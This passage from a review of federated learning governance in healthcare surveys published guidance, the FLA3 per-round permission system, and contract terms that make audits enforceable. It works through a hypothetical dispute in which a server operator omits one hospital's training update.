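Three recent publications contain recommendations for governing a federated project. Like the voluntary standards in the previous section, these become binding only if a consortium includes them in its agreement.

Singapore's data protection commission released a guide on federated learning on 20 July 2026 (MLex, 2026). The accompanying *Federated Learning Deployment Guide* from GovTech, the government's technology agency, gives practical advice but does not replace legal assessment.

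GovTech's *Governance, Approval, and Cost Considerations* lists topics for a federation agreement, including admission, suspension, exit, and access to models, metrics and logs. The list does not mention a participant's right to audit the operator or another participant. Access to logs is the closest item, but its value depends on what the logs contain. GovTech's *Privacy and Security Controls* sets out a minimum log for a pilot, which covers who took part, when each round started and ended, the settings, who dropped out, and where the operator stored the models. If the operator leaves out B and records it as a dropout, this log will contain only the operator's claim that B dropped out.

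GovTech's *From Simulation to Cross-Silo Cloud Deployment* lists an auditor among the people who need access to the system, but its table of responsibilities leaves the auditor out. The consortium has to decide who appoints the auditor and what the auditor may examine.

*A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (McWeeney, 2026) addresses academic medical centres. It rates the data and the model separately as high or low risk, then matches the review to those ratings.

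| Data risk | Model risk | What the AI governance review covers | What the security review requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Suitability, performance across sites, fairness, memorisation, resistance to attack | Vetted administrators, minimum access for each role, and homomorphic encryption, differential privacy or both |
| High | Low | Memorisation, resistance to attack | Vetted administrators, minimum access |
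| Low | High | Suitability, performance across sites, fairness, resistance to attack | Minimum access, with extra scrutiny of project leads and site administrators |
| Low | Low | A shortened review | Minimum access |

Reviewers examine documents such as model descriptions, test results, the qualifications of people in each role, and the files that set permissions and privacy measures. These documents show how the consortium planned to train, which is useful before the first round, but they can't show whether the server included B's update in round 12.

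The framework uses the roles in FLARE, NVIDIA's toolkit: a project administrator, an administrator for each organisation, leads who direct the training, and ordinary members. Each site can set its own access and privacy rules, which gives it some control over what runs on its machines. A committee of site representatives oversees the modelling, but McWeeney suggests that the site with the most mature AI governance could lead the evaluation for all the sites. If that site also runs the server and develops the model, it would be reviewing its own work.

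Two of McWeeney's co-authors work for NVIDIA, as the paper discloses. The paper presents the framework as an illustration, not a validated checklist. Its general advice does not depend on FLARE, but it is not an independent assessment of the toolkit.

*Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) recommends a written federation agreement that settles each party's role under data protection law, access to code and models, how incidents are reported, and what happens when a patient or institution withdraws. It also recommends a plan for responding to poisoning that defines when to return to an earlier model.

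Their most useful proposal for participants is a fairness audit. It measures how well the model performs at each site and for each patient group, and identifies sites that contribute rare cases but receive a poor model. Training stops if differences in performance exceed agreed limits, and all sites can receive the report. The audit could protect a site like the children's hospital in the earlier examples, where a filter might keep excluding the hospital's updates. The hospital could demand the report only if the agreement made the audit compulsory.

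### Enforcing permissions while training runs

A hospital's approval to take part can expire during training. If the software checks permissions only when the hospital joins, the hospital can keep contributing after its approval ends. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) present FLA3, a system that checks permissions in every round. They derived five requirements from data protection and research rules in several jurisdictions.

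| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Authenticated participation | The system verifies which institution each computer belongs to |
| Permission for each study | Approval for one study does not cover another |
| Limited roles | A participant may train and evaluate, while an observer may only evaluate |
| Time limits | Permission ends when an approval or agreement expires |
| Accounting | The system logs all security-relevant actions |

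When a hospital asks to take part at time $t$, the server evaluates

$$\text{allow} = (t < t_{\text{study}}) \land \text{member} \land (t < t_{\text{membership}}) \land \text{role permits action}$$

where $\land$ means "and", and the two limits are the expiry times of the study and of the hospital's membership. If B's membership expires after round 11, the server refuses B in round 12, before it combines the updates.

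The server also refuses if it cannot evaluate a condition, for instance because B's expiry date is missing from the request. This *fail-closed* design prevents a participant from gaining access by withholding information, but a clerical error can also shut out an honest hospital. The agreement should therefore require immediate notice of a refusal and a quick way to correct mistakes.

FLA3 records the information it used for each decision and the result. It signs the record only if someone has configured a signing key, so a consortium should require signing. Even then, the decisions, log and signatures come from the server's side, so a dishonest operator who controls the key could omit a record or sign a false one. Hospitals can make this harder by keeping copies of the records or adding each record's hash to the shared transcript.

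The records also cover only whether a participant was allowed to take part, so FLA3 could correctly admit B and the server could still leave B's update out of the average without the records showing it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not validate the updates, and they have not yet tested it with secure aggregation.

All 47 tests of the permission rules gave the expected result, including 19 attempts to bypass the rules with missing, duplicate or malformed information. The tests cannot show that the rules match the hospitals' real approvals, because people have to translate those approvals into rules by hand.

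Zhang and colleagues also installed the platform at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia, showing that it could operate under the institutions' different network restrictions. However, approvals for live training across these sites were still pending, so the installation does not show that the audit records work in a real dispute.

For the medical results, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate simulation. They divided 54,446 blood samples from an English donor study among the 25 centres that had collected them, and trained a model across the centres to detect iron deficiency. The average AUC was 0.872, the same as for training on pooled data, compared with 0.845 when each centre trained alone. They conclude that enforcing the rules does not reduce accuracy. But the experiment did not compare training with and without the rules, which could still reduce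 accuracy if they excluded a centre whose data the model needed.

An earlier review by the same group found that 87 of 89 federated learning methods for healthcare did not authenticate the participating computers. This is a serious gap because an audit cannot assign responsibility for an update if nobody knows who sent it. But the count does not show how many working networks lack authentication, because it covers published methods, and another review that Zhang and colleagues cite found that only about 5% of healthcare studies involved real deployment.

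### Evidence from working consortia

Zhang and colleagues write that deployed systems such as FeTS and MELLODDY, a consortium of drug companies, rely on organisational measures instead of permission checks throughout training. These measures can include audits, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Barbereau and colleagues report who audited these consortia, what the auditors examined or what they found. McWeeney's framework draws on the first year of the US National Cancer Institute's federated network, which used FLARE. The framework proposes reviews but does not include the results of one.

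Barbereau and colleagues suggest that a financial regulator could oversee banks' joint training of a fraud detector because the regulator has no interest in the model's outputs. They offer this as a possible arrangement, not a pilot result.

The national privacy regulator assessed the Swedish heart-failure pilot mentioned earlier. That assessment concerned privacy, so it provides little evidence about whether an audit could resolve a dispute over a missing update.

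Outside scrutiny may also be difficult if a consortium hires a commercial platform. According to Zhang and colleagues, Rhino Federated Computing runs projects across several institutions, but its governance design is proprietary and has not appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. Customers of such a platform would need a contractual right to inspect how it enforces its rules.

### Terms that make an audit enforceable

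A clause that promises "reasonable cooperation with audits" leaves the parties to argue about the details once they distrust one another. The table separates published recommendations from terms inferred from the checks in earlier sections. The recommendation on liability comes from UHasselt Biomedical Data Sciences, which advises partners to define their responsibilities, rights and liabilities.

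| Term | Recommended in published guidance | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for each round | Participants, times, settings and dropouts (GovTech) | Signed receipts, model hashes, reasons for each refusal, and proof of correct combination |
| Retention | Backups of run records, participant lists and logs (GovTech) | Keep the evidence while anyone uses the model, and until the time limit for legal claims expires |
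| Choice of auditor | An auditor role with access to the system (GovTech) | The hospital that requests the audit chooses from a list agreed in advance |
| Payment | None | The requesting hospital pays first, and a party that broke the rules repays it |
| Confidentiality | Minimum access for each role (McWeeney) | The auditor examines patient files and updates on their owner's premises and reports only the findings |
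| Triggers | Defined triggers for returning to an earlier model (Ellrott and colleagues) | A failed check starts an audit without a vote |
| Deadlines | None for audit evidence | Receipts within the round and other evidence within days |
| Suspension | A procedure for suspending participants (GovTech) | It also applies to the operator, and nobody may suspend a hospital for requesting an audit |
| Rollback | Restore the last approved model and block the faulty one (GovTech's *Appendices*) | The agreement states who decides and how far back to go |
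| Liability | Define each partner's liabilities (UHasselt Biomedical Data Sciences) | A party that breaks the rules pays for repeated training and lost credit |
| Rights after leaving | Decide which rights survive (Ellrott and colleagues) | A former member can still request evidence about rounds it took part in |

The agreement needs a rule for missing evidence. Without one, an operator could delete an incriminating record and then argue that nobody can prove a violation. The rule can be that a party is presumed to have broken the agreement if it fails to produce evidence it had to keep. It should allow for exceptions, such as a fire that destroyed the records.

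These duties should bind every hospital as well as the operator, since the laws in the previous section rarely entitle one participant to audit another. B would have to keep its updates, data commitments and training records, and let an auditor compare a sample of its committed scans with the original patient files, as far as confidentiality permits.

A hospital could misuse the same rights to burden a competitor with repeated audits. Making the requesting hospital pay upfront discourages this, but it could also deter a small hospital with a justified complaint. A consortium could pay for a fixed number of audits from a shared fund and charge hospitals only for further requests.

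### When an update goes missing

Suppose the three hospitals have adopted the inferred terms. After round 12, B checks the transcript and finds that the server admitted only A and C, so the combined update is 0.114 instead of 0.20.

B has a signed receipt showing that its submission arrived 20 minutes before the deadline. It also has an inclusion proof, which shows that the transcript contains the submission but doesn't show whether the server used the update. The list of admitted hospitals shows that the server did not use it.

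The operator might dismiss the problem as a lost connection. In GovTech's example incident scale, repeated dropouts fall into the second-lowest category, which staff can investigate during normal support hours. The scale does not include wrongly omitted updates, so under the hospitals' agreement they trigger an immediate audit, with the following steps and illustrative deadlines.

1. On day 1, B sends its receipt, the inclusion proof and the list of admitted hospitals to the operator and the other members. The operator pauses training, and everyone preserves their records.
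2. By day 3, the operator must explain the omission and provide the evidence behind its decision.
3. If B disputes the explanation, it chooses an auditor from the agreed list by day 5.
4. By day 15, the auditor reports to all three hospitals, without disclosing any update.

The auditor checks the receipt against the deadline and looks for a record of a refusal. With secure aggregation, A and C can provide further evidence, because the server could not obtain a usable total without B unless A and C helped remove the masks they shared with B. If the operator asked for this help after issuing B's receipt, A and C's messages show that it treated B as absent when it already had B's submission.

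| Finding | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|
| B's approval had expired, and a signed record shows the refusal | The exclusion stands, B pays the auditor, and B can return once it has a new approval |
| B's update failed an agreed check | The exclusion stands, but B can challenge the check for future rounds |
| The operator treated a punctual submission as a dropout | The operator pays for the audit, and B receives its lost credit and chooses whether to ask for a rollback |
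| The operator cannot explain the omission or has lost the evidence | The hospitals treat it as a breach unless the operator proves an accepted excuse |

Repeating round 12 from the round 11 model to correct a wrongful omission can expose B's patients. The first attempt revealed a weighted total of 800 for A and C. If both submit the same updates again, the correct total is 2,000. Anyone who knows both totals can subtract them to get 1,200, then divide by B's 3,000 records to recover its update of 0.4. Secure aggregation cannot prevent this because it reveals the total each time. Even if A and C train again with different batches, the difference may come close to B's update.

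B should therefore be able to choose whether the hospitals repeat the round with enough noise to protect B's update, or continue from the faulty model and include B from round 13 onwards. If B chooses the second option, it should still receive credit for its lost contribution to round 12. If the model is already in clinical use, the hospitals should also test whether the omission made it unsafe for some patients, and return to the older model if it did.

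If the server had left out A's update instead, a rollback would be pointless because the model would be the same with or without it, as in the earlier example. A would still be entitled to its credit and to an explanation.

The longer a hospital waits to check, the more training a rollback would discard. The agreement could therefore require hospitals to request a rollback within two rounds, but let them claim lost credit until the evidence expires.

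If B leaves after the dispute, the operator should revoke B's access to future rounds but keep the evidence from earlier ones. B's updates from rounds 1 to 11 still influence the shared model, and B may need that evidence if a patient or regulator later asks how the consortium used B's data.
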